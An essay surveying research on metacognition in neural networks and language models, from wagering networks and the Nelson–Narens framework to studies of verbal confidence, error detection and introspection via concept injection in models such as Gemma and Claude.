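Their task network had 7 input units, one for each segment of a digit on a digital watch, 100 hidden units, and 10 output units, one for each digit. Its hidden units fed a wagering network with 100 hidden units and two outputs, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. The researchers trained the wagering network to bet high when the task network named the digit correctly and low when it did not. They repeated this with ten pairs of networks over 200 rounds of training.

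The bets got worse until about round 40 and then improved. At the start the task network was nearly always wrong, so the wagering network did well by mostly betting low. By round 40 the task network was right about half the time, and the bets were no better than chance. After that the task network became more accurate and the wagering network bet high more often. Good betting late in training is weak evidence of monitoring, since a network that always bet high would also have done well. Round 40 is the better test, because always making the same bet does no better than chance when half the answers are right, and at that point the wagering network could not yet tell right answers from wrong ones.

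In another simulation, Cleeremans and colleagues trained an observer to reproduce the state of all 35 units of a smaller task network from that network's five hidden units alone. The observer's error fell steadily, and for part of the training it reproduced these states better than the task network recognised digits. The observer therefore learned a representation of the object level that the designers had not built in.

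Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, extended the method to three tasks from experiments with people. One simulated blindsight, in which people with brain damage can locate objects they do not report seeing. The task network learned to reproduce its input as its output. A comparator with connections fixed by the designers subtracted one from the other, unit by unit, to measure the error. The wagering network learned only how to turn these differences into a bet.

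With noisy inputs instead of clear ones, the task network's accuracy fell only from 80% to 78.5%, but the share of trials on which the bet suited the answer fell from 66% to 48.5%. Pasquali and colleagues interpreted the drop in suitable bets as a failure to bet advantageously, like the patient's.

Their detailed results support a different reading. With noisy inputs, the task network was right on 94% of the trials with high bets and 72% of those with low bets, compared with 92% and 66% with clear inputs. The gamma between bets and correctness was almost the same, at .70 for noisy inputs and .71 for clear ones, although the AUROC, which counts ties, was lower for noisy inputs, at 0.64 against 0.70. The larger change was in how often the network bet high, which fell from 55% of trials with clear inputs to 31% with noisy ones. Most of the apparent loss of monitoring was therefore a shift in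 the threshold for a high bet. Koriat and Goldsmith drew the same distinction between monitoring and threshold for people deciding whether to answer. Even with clear inputs, the network would have done better by always betting high, because a high bet would have suited 80% of its answers.

The simulation of grammar learning tested whether betting carries over to new material. Pasquali and colleagues first trained the wagering network on random patterns. They then reset the task network, left the wagering network's weights unchanged, and trained the task network on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. After short training, the task network was right on 72% of strings, with a gamma of .40 for the bets. After long training, it was right on 98%, with a gamma of .69, though this gamma rests on very few errors. The wagering network had learned something about the comparator's output that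 did not depend on the task.

In a gambling task with four decks of cards, the wagering network took its input directly from the task network's hidden units, and the two networks learned at the same time. When the researchers gave the wagering network a low learning rate, its bets improved later than the choice of decks, but with a high rate both improved together.

The wagering networks have separate levels, monitoring, and asymmetry, since information flows only from the task network to the wagering network. They lack control, like the spies in Nelson and Narens's comparison. Pasquali and colleagues assumed that such representations allow control from above but did not explore it, so a low bet never led the task network to change its answer.

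### Who assigned the levels

| Design | Monitoring | Control | Source of the model of the object level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational metareasoning | Results of each computation | Computes further or stops | Designer's probabilities, updated by results |
| MIDCA 1.3 | Trace of each reasoning phase | Replaces the planner | Designer's trace format and expectations |
| Soar | Description of the impasse | Resolves the impasse | Designer's substate format, filled in by stored and learned knowledge |
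| Wagering networks | Hidden units, or differences between input and output | None | Learning, with a designed comparator in two of the 2010 simulations |

Some recent designs assign the levels in a similar way. In *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026), a training run is the object level and a language model supervises it. Other researchers have added a controller that decides whether a language model should retry a problem. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) finds that most current frameworks for language-model agents lack an explicit layer that monitors and regulates the whole run.

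The developers of an ordinary language model do not assign any part of the network to the object level or the meta level. They choose the layers and the training method, and training sets the weights. If some activations monitor others, researchers have to find the monitoring ones and establish their role by experiment.

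## What makes one process meta to another

In the Nelson–Narens framework, process M is meta to process O when M monitors, models and controls O, and O has no model of M. Because the relation is asymmetric, no process can be meta to itself. A system can still check its own work, but the checking has to differ from the work, such as in when it happens or what information it uses.

### What the comparison with logic leaves out

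Hilbert's metamathematics is the study of mathematical proofs. "2 + 2 = 4" is a statement about numbers within arithmetic, while "no proof in this system ends in 0 = 1" is a metamathematical statement about arithmetic. Carnap similarly distinguished an object language from the metalanguage that describes it. In an English textbook of German grammar, German is the object language and English is the metalanguage.

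One language can also be both object language and metalanguage. A German grammar written in German is an everyday example, and Carnap showed that some formal languages can describe their own grammar. In logic, then, whether a statement is "meta" depends on what it is about.

The analogy fails on control, because a metalanguage describes its object language without controlling it. A grammarian can point out that a sentence is ungrammatical without stopping anyone from saying it, whereas the woman who doubts the answer "Sydney" withholds it. A metalanguage is like the spy in Nelson and Narens's comparison, who has information but no power. A formal language also stays the same while a logician describes it, but a memory search keeps changing, so a description of it soon goes out of date.

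Logic also suggests that the meta level must describe the object level in concepts. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) argues that representing one's own thoughts this way requires concepts such as that of a self, and that calling a process "metacognition" does not show that it involves such concepts. Proust prefers a functional definition based on Nelson and Narens, in which metacognition is a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity. A system could meet this definition without a concept of itself.

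### A relation between roles

In their 1994 restatement, Nelson and Narens treated "meta" as a relation between processes, not a fixed level. They compared stacked levels to courts of appeal. An appeal court reviews a trial court's judgment, and a higher court may review the appeal court's judgment. The appeal court is meta to the trial court and an object for the higher court. Similarly, a student can distrust her confidence in an answer because she always feels sure about capitals. Her distrust is about her confidence, which is about her answer.

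The boundary between levels can also be fuzzy. When the woman thinks of where Australia's parliament sits, she is choosing a cue, which counts as control. But she is also recalling a fact about Australia, which is object-level work.

The framework therefore requires two distinguishable roles but not two modules. One way to distinguish them is to test whether one can change while the other stays the same. Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions came close to this, because they made monitoring worse at the same level of recall. A more demanding test is to examine the information each role relies on.

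### Three accounts of confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, asked whether a choice and the confidence in it rest on the same internal evidence. Suppose a woman has to say whether a pattern is moving left or right. Her evidence for the choice, $X_{act}$, is +1 for a rightward pattern or −1 for a leftward one, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. She answers "right" if $X_{act}$ is positive and "left" otherwise. If both directions are equally likely, the probability that the pattern is moving right is

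$$P(\text{right} \mid X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2X}}$$

On the first-order account, her confidence is based on the same evidence as her choice. If $X_{act}$ is 0.5, she answers "right" with a confidence of 0.73, and if it is −0.5, she answers "left" with the same confidence. Her confidence cannot fall below 0.5, because any evidence that favoured the other answer would have made her choose it.

On the post-decisional account, more evidence arrives after the choice and she adds it to what she had. Suppose she answers "right" on evidence of 0.5 and then receives a new sample of −1.5. The total is −1, and the same formula gives "right" a probability of 0.12, so she can tell that she has probably made a mistake.

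On the second-order account, her confidence rests on a separate variable, $X_{conf}$, which is correlated with $X_{act}$. She cannot read $X_{act}$ directly, so she uses her answer as evidence about it. Fleming and Daw point out that this is the same computation as judging another person's answer.

Suppose the two variables are equally noisy and their noise has a correlation of 0.6. If $X_{conf}$ is 0, it favours neither direction, and on the other two accounts her confidence would be 0.5. But with $X_{conf}$ at 0, she would answer "right" 69% of the time if the pattern were moving right and 31% of the time if it were moving left. So if she answers "right", her confidence should be 0.69. If $X_{conf}$ were −1 instead, her confidence in "right" would be 0.34, so on this account she can also detect errors.

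The accounts differ in two predictions. The simple first-order account cannot produce confidence below 0.5 in a choice between two options. Only the second-order account predicts that answering will change a person's confidence when her evidence about the world stays the same.

Fleming and Daw found support for the second prediction in an anagram experiment. People were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when they rated their confidence after deciding rather than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar improvement in two further experiments. The second-order account also predicts lower confidence after a decision, but the drop was not significant in the anagram experiment and appeared in only one of the other two.

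*Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* also supports post-decisional processing. It reports brain recordings in which evidence kept building up after people had chosen, even without new sensory input. The accounts are compatible because the first-order model is a special case of the post-decisional model, which is a special case of the second-order model.

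All three accounts can explain why, as the evidence gets stronger, people's confidence rises when they are right and falls when they are wrong. A model whose confidence predicts its accuracy could therefore fit any of them.

Fleming and Daw's test is also stricter than the framework because it requires a separate evaluation that can conflict with the system's choice. A first-order system could compare its evidence with a threshold and withhold weak answers, which would involve both monitoring and control, but it would lack this separate evaluation. Finding one is good evidence of two roles, but its absence does not prove that there is only one.

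### Confidence stored after the answer

In a language model, the probabilities that select the answer correspond to $X_{act}$. The limit of 0.5 does not apply to open questions, where the most probable answer might have a probability of only 0.2. A first-order model could then correctly report that its answer is probably wrong. For open questions, a better test is whether verbal confidence contains information that the answer probabilities lack.

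In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues investigated when Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence in an answer and what information it uses. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. The model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so those at the line break cannot reflect the later request for a rating. If they already contain the confidence, the model must have computed it without being asked.

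Steering at the line break raised or lowered the ratings, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon also changed them, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the colon before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token.

Kumaran and colleagues then replaced the answer tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer access its answer. On questions where it had been confident, its rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original layer 25 activations at the line break alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Conversely, replacing only the activations at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

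The line break might only store the answer, so they also swapped its activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar confidence controlled for the disruption that any swap causes. The rating changed while the visible question and answer stayed the same, which is the kind of evidence the relational definition requires.

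To trace the route, the researchers used a shorter prompt and blocked one position from reading another. Blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from reading the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came in earlier layers, so confidence seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

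Kumaran and colleagues also compared the line-break activations with six measures of the answer tokens' log-probabilities, including their average and minimum. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in verbal confidence, and the activations explained a further 38%. For comparison, the model's rating of the same question in an earlier run explained 40%.

This is evidence against a simple readout of the answer's probability, but it does not rule out every first-order account. The six measures cover only the tokens of the answer the model gave, not the probabilities of competing answers, which also come from the process that selected the answer. A model might be less confident because a second answer was nearly as probable, and this could account for some of the additional 38%.

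Verbal confidence was not more accurate for containing this extra information. Its AUROC of 0.71 was slightly below the 0.75 of the average log-probability.

The main results held for numerical ratings, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. They held only partly for Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Restoring or swapping the line-break activations changed Magistral's confidence, but replacing them with an average did not. Its reasoning text also contained information about confidence, so the model could probably use sources other than those activations.

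### Detecting its own errors

If the stored signal is a separate evaluation, it should help the model recognise mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let the model answer again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

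Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it detected some of its errors but missed most of them. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

Log-probability predicted with an AUROC of 0.668 whether the model would accept an answer, and adding verbal confidence raised this to 0.832. The contrast was clearer among wrong answers, where log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), while verbal confidence reached 0.737.

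A probe on the line-break activations did better still, with a score of 0.958 for the wrong answers. The score measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right. This suggests that the model has largely formed its verdict by the line break, before it processes the request to check the answer.

The researchers also tried to predict which corrections would succeed. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Verbal confidence and the model's other outputs did not predict which ones were right. The line-break probe predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.774 in the same test on Qwen. Gemma's activations may therefore contain a little information about whether it can find a better answer, but its verbal confidence does not reflect it.

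Kumaran and colleagues again disrupted the answer tokens, which left the model almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. But replacing only the line break with an average did no harm, because the last token of the answer carried the same signal. Disrupting both positions at layer 27 did more damage than disrupting the last answer token alone. The model's error detection therefore doesn't depend on any single position, and the last answer token is part of both the answer and its evaluation. This overlap would be a problem for a definition based on modules, but one based on roles allows it.

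Other models do not always gain from a second evaluation. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked five small models whether their own multiple-choice answers were true and compared these self-checks with the answer probabilities. On a set of science questions, the self-check raised the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.555 to 0.886. On questions about common misconceptions, it lowered the AUROC of TinyLlama, a much smaller model, from 0.562 to 0.363. TinyLlama's result shows that a self-check can differ from the answer probability and still be misleading.

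### Recognising a name

Language models also have a signal that acts before they answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, features in the network favour declining to answer. When the question concerns a familiar person or thing, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers. For example, it can name Michael Jordan's sport but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not know. When the researchers activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model invented the answer that he plays chess.

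Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found directions in Google's Gemma models that carry similar signals. Steering with them made a model refuse questions about things it knew or invent facts about things it didn't know. The researchers found the directions in the base model, before chat training, but steering with them also changed refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism. Steering also interfered with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the place where the model produces its answer.

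This resembles the fast feeling of knowing that starts or stops a memory search. The signal comes before the answer, affects whether the model answers, and can interfere with retrieval. But it is also part of the answering circuit, and it detects familiar names. A name can be familiar even when the model lacks the relevant fact or has it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic. Steering still worked on this wrong answer, so the mechanism does not depend on the model having the correct fact.

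A refusal need not involve such a signal. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied "I don't know!", although it answered correctly without that instruction. The model's reply fitted the role and was not a report on what it knew.

### A separate role or another step in the task

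On one reading, Gemma's stored confidence fills a meta-level role. It takes in information about the answer, researchers can change it without changing the answer, and it is more than a copy of the answer's log-probability. It also affects the model's statements about the answer. In a related study, steering Gemma's confidence changed how often it abstained, which is relevant to control.

On the other reading, the stored confidence is one more intermediate result. Language models store many things for later use, such as facts about a person at the last token of the person's name, and nobody calls those facts a meta level. When the prompt asks for a confidence rating, producing the rating is itself the task, and the activations at the line break are a step towards it.

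The two readings differ on whether the signal concerns how the model found its answer or only whether the answer fits the question. Kumaran and colleagues' follow-up offers some evidence for the narrower reading. When they asked Gemma to check answers it had not produced, it distinguished right from wrong better than it did with its own answers, even when the wrong ones were plausible. The line-break activations again predicted its verdicts. This kind of checking does not require information about how an answer was found.

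This is not an objection for Fleming and Daw, who treat judging oneself and judging another person as the same computation. It matters more for Nelson and Narens, who require information to pass from the object level to the meta level. The blocking experiments show that information passes from the answer tokens to the line break. But steering the position that produces the answer's first token did not affect confidence, which suggests that the model evaluates the finished answer more than the process that produced it.

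In a more direct test, a researcher would change how the model produces an answer, keep the wording the same and check whether the model's confidence changes. The researcher would also have to check that the change had not affected the confidence report only through ordinary task processing, a problem that tests of introspection also face.

The stored confidence therefore meets the relational definition if the object level includes the finished answer, but the case is weaker if the object level is only the process of finding it. The known-entity features are harder to classify. There is a stronger case that they exert control, because they influence whether the model answers and can interfere with retrieval. The case that they monitor is weaker, because they respond to a familiar name before the model has retrieved the fact. They fall near the fuzzy boundary that Nelson and Narens allowed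 for, where one signal both helps do the task and regulates it.

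## Whether a network's self-reports draw on its own processing

A self-report can be correct without monitoring, the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. A woman who says she probably knows the capital of Australia may have a sense of the answer or may have reasoned that she knows most capitals. A language model could likewise predict its own success from how hard a question looks, or describe itself by reading the text it has just written. To show that a report reflects monitoring, researchers have to find out where its information came from.

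### Direct access and cues in people

Psychologists had this dispute first, about the feeling of knowing. On a direct-access account, the feeling comes from checking memory itself and detecting that "Canberra" is there, although the woman cannot yet recall it. Koriat argued instead that she judges from cues. The question may sound familiar, or she may think of a first letter or the parliament building. Her feeling of knowing is stronger when more comes to mind and when it comes more easily. These cues usually lead to the right judgment, because people tend to recall fragments of what they know. But wrong fragments also strengthen the feeling, which would explain why confidence poorly predicted accuracy on Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions.

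The experiment in which Jameson, Narens and colleagues flashed answers to participants also fits the cue account better. The flash improved recall but hardly changed the feeling-of-knowing ratings. If participants had based their ratings on a direct check of memory, the ratings should have risen too.

A judgment inferred from cues can still be monitoring. The fragments that come to the woman's mind are products of her own search that nobody else can see, while the wording of the question is available to anyone. Whether her judgment draws on her own processing is therefore a separate issue from whether she infers it or reads it directly.

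In 1994, Nelson and Narens conceded that people's own reports may predict their performance no better than other people's results do, which fits the 1986 finding on general-knowledge questions. They thought the reports still mattered because people act on them. For example, a student chooses what to study based on what she thinks she knows, even when she is wrong.

### Judging the sampling temperature

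Many researchers who study language models also require privileged access, which is information about a system's own states that an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs could not obtain. The natural test is whether the system's reports about those states are more accurate than such an observer's guesses.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection that does not require privileged access. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They rejected one example for lacking this link, in which Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 was asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. The model cannot read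 aloud, and it was most likely imitating human writers' accounts of their work.

The example they accepted concerns the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the network gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the token's probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and at 2 they become 67% and 33%.

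The network computes the scores before the temperature has any effect, so it can learn about the setting only from tokens it has already produced. At a low temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 correctly estimated that its temperature was "relatively low" because its recent responses had been consistent and accurate. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the report through the text.

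In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could have learned about it the same way. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, an outsider could always match the system's own report by running a much larger analysis of the network.

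In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. Some prompts specified a "factual" sentence, some a "crazy" one, and some neither. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the actual setting.

The models also judged sentences that other models had written. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and their accuracy was no better than chance in either case. A model could have an advantage over an outsider because it has computed a probability for every token it wrote, and many improbable tokens would suggest a high temperature. These models showed no sign of using that information.

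### Injecting a concept

A more direct test is to change a model's activations while leaving its input text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain a vector for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

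A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent and claimed to detect a thought before naming the right concept. The required order excludes cases where the model could have learned about the injection from its own text. In one such reply, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injection. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The released models never falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

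Lindsey tested whether injection just makes the model more likely to say "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. Another test checked whether the model claims to detect a thought as an excuse to mention the concept. The prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections.

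Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the vector after the reply had no similar effect. The visible conversation was the same in each case, so the model's judgment must have depended partly on its activations from before the reply.

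Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes, and the state's influence on the report must not pass through the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than a direct translation of the state into words. A model that says "I am thinking about love" only because an injection made "love" the most likely next word would fail the fourth criterion. Lindsey presents only indirect evidence that the Claude models meet it.

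### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported detecting a thought when there was no injection. Excluding garbled and off-topic replies, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7% at the best layer for each. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of cases, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

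When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words similar to the injected concept. If a model had partial access to that concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled it, much as a person who cannot recall "Canberra" might think of another Australian city.

Correct guesses about the injected concept seem to come from the ordinary effect of steering, which makes a model talk about that concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, which appeared after about 12 words. At one of the layers, correct guesses took about 43 words on average. The model therefore seems to detect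 a change without identifying what it is.

Their controls show how much even this detection depends on the set-up. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one of the better layers, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. However, at the better layers Qwen claimed to detect a thought more often than it made any of these false claims, so a general tendency to agree does not explain all of its detection claims.

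### How an injection leads to a report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection leads Gemma 3 27B to answer "yes". They used a transcoder, a separately trained approximation of part of the network, to divide the network's computation into features. Some features, which they call gates, make the model answer "no" by default. Just after the injected layer, a very large number of other features, called "evidence carriers", respond weakly to the injection, each to its own kinds of vector. Together they suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes".

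When Macar and colleagues held the gates at their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tested identification separately, by starting the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought and letting it name the concept. Holding the gates in the same way reduced correct naming less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detection and identification depend on largely different parts of the network. Copying the gates' activity from an injected run into an ordinary one made the model report an injected thought up to 25% of the time, although nothing had been injected.

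The mechanism does more than push the model towards answering "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and steered from one to the other, and the reverse. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. If the mechanism worked along a single direction, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it.

The low detection rates may also partly reflect a tendency not to report detections. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model's reports, like those of Koriat and Goldsmith's students, depend on a threshold as well as on monitoring. Detection also depends on training. The base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, reported detecting a thought about as often without an injection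 as with one. In another model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that avoids yes-or-no questions. The model reads ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the altered token or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use anything it had already written in its reply. On average, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of the other trials. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers had kept the concepts each model located best.

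Zou and colleagues also found separate groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. Gate heads affect whether a model reports a change, and router heads affect which position it reports. When the researchers redirected the router heads to a different position, the models most often reported the new position.

However, locating an injection may not require much insight into the network's processing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. Early in training, the model answered at chance, but a linear probe on its activations was already right 98.3% of the time. By the end of base training, the model itself was right 89.6% of the time. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2%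 of the time, against 11.3% for a control. The network's design alone therefore carries traces of the injection to the place where the model answers. A model could learn to report such a trace without gaining access to the rest of its processing.

### Changing a belief while the text stays the same

A meta level should be informed about the process that does the task, but injected thoughts are unrelated to the task. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models questions such as "What is the capital of France?", often with a false claim that it is New York. They treated the representations of "Paris" and "New York" as competing beliefs and measured how dominant each was while the model reasoned, by copying activations into a separate run of the same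 model and checking how often the resulting text named each city.

They then tested whether the models could predict if each belief's dominance would be low, medium or high. The method, adapted from neurofeedback, gave each model 30 labelled examples but no definition of the labels. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Each model also predicted its own labels better than the other model's when the two differed.

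To test causation, the researchers kept the text the same and injected an activation that represented the false answer. Gemma's predictions of high dominance for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, and its predictions of low dominance fell from 54% to 20%. Injecting an unrelated belief had little effect. The predictions therefore depended on something besides the visible text.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that the original predictions did not require access to internal states. They trained a linear probe on uncontextualised embeddings, the representations tokens have before the network processes them in context. The probe received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the claim in the prompt. It matched or exceeded the accuracy that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reported. When predicting the dominance of the true answer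 in Gemma, for example, the probe was right 57% of the time and the model 48%. The names may be enough because well-known names behave differently from rare ones.

The injection result still stands, but this allows another possible explanation for it. If the model predicts dominance from the names in the question, injecting a representation of one name could disturb that calculation and change the prediction, even if the model has no information about how dominant the belief was. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that confirming a second-order mechanism would require further analysis of the network.

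### The case against introspection

Singh and colleagues have a more general objection, which applies to Lindsey's experiment even though it meets the condition of privileged access. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A test of introspection must require information about the model's internal states that the input does not provide.
2. Meeting this condition is not enough, because everything a network does depends on its activations. A model that judges whether a review is positive uses them too, and nobody calls that introspection.
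3. Introspection in the strong sense also requires a second-order representation, which represents something about another state of the model. An example is "my answer was a guess".
4. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials.
5. A model that only detects unusual states could therefore succeed without representing that anyone had altered its activations.

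They conclude that success in the experiment does not establish introspection in this sense. To separate the two explanations, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but nobody alters its activations. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", the models reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original trials but also often classified the gaslight trials as injections.

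Singh and colleagues then let the models choose a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injection from text manipulation. These models' reports therefore do not specifically track changes to their activations.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) describes this critique as a question of leakage versus access. In first-order leakage, an injection affects the report by disturbing the model's ordinary processing, for example by making the model less sure of everything. In second-order access, the model represents the fact that its processing has changed and reports the change.

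Ferrara asked eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights whether their computation had changed. Their answers distinguished real interventions from sham ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5007. Yet in two models Ferrara examined, the information was available in the activations, where linear probes detected the interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model trained for the task reported the interventions almost perfectly.

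One model, Qwen2.5 7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after an intervention. Its confidence separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. This looks more like leakage than access, because the intervention affected the model's confidence without leading it to report a change.

Ferrara's negative result conflicts with the success of Zou and colleagues' models, some of which were no larger than Ferrara's. The tasks differed, and Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model. Such choices matter a great deal, since moving the injection from the first layer to a slightly later one reduced accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7% in Rubin and colleagues' experiment. A failure in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model has no access to its own processing.

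### Why detecting an anomaly may still be monitoring

The best reply to Singh and colleagues is that the models do detect anomalies, but that this detection can itself be introspective. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting a change inside the network is introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. In their task, the text is the same wherever the injection occurs, so a model that reports the right position must be using information from its activations.

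The gaslight test does not refute this reply. Telling a model that it is obsessed with sushi changes its internal state, so a system that monitors for unusual states should respond to the prompt as well as to an injection. The test shows that the models cannot identify the source of the anomaly. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, and that a model could pass their three-way test without any second-order representation.

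People's monitoring may be similarly unspecific. If Koriat is right about cues, the woman may not be able to say what produced her feeling of knowing, yet psychologists still count it as monitoring. Singh and colleagues object to a stronger claim, that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own activations. They accept that an inferential kind of introspection would be easier to establish.

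The reply is incomplete, because a report could be accurate and causally linked to an internal change while the mechanism behind it represents hardly anything about the network's processing. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Gemma's circuit is more complex, since it combines weak signals from many kinds of vector. Zou and colleagues also found that size alone does not explain their results, because injecting random vectors of the same size left their models' accuracy below chance. But a complex circuit could still detect a change without representing the processing involved. Singh and colleagues suggest that stronger evidence would include a signal that covers different kinds of abnormal processing and that the network uses for purposes such as hedging or control.

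### Whether the framework requires privileged access

Privileged access is a stricter requirement than any in the Nelson–Narens framework. The framework requires the meta level to receive information from the object level, but it does not require that nobody else could reach the same conclusion. Even if a brain scan could predict exactly which answers a woman would recall, her feeling of knowing would still be monitoring. Nelson and Narens continued to study people's judgments while accepting in 1994 that other people's results might predict just as well as those judgments, which makes sense only on this view.

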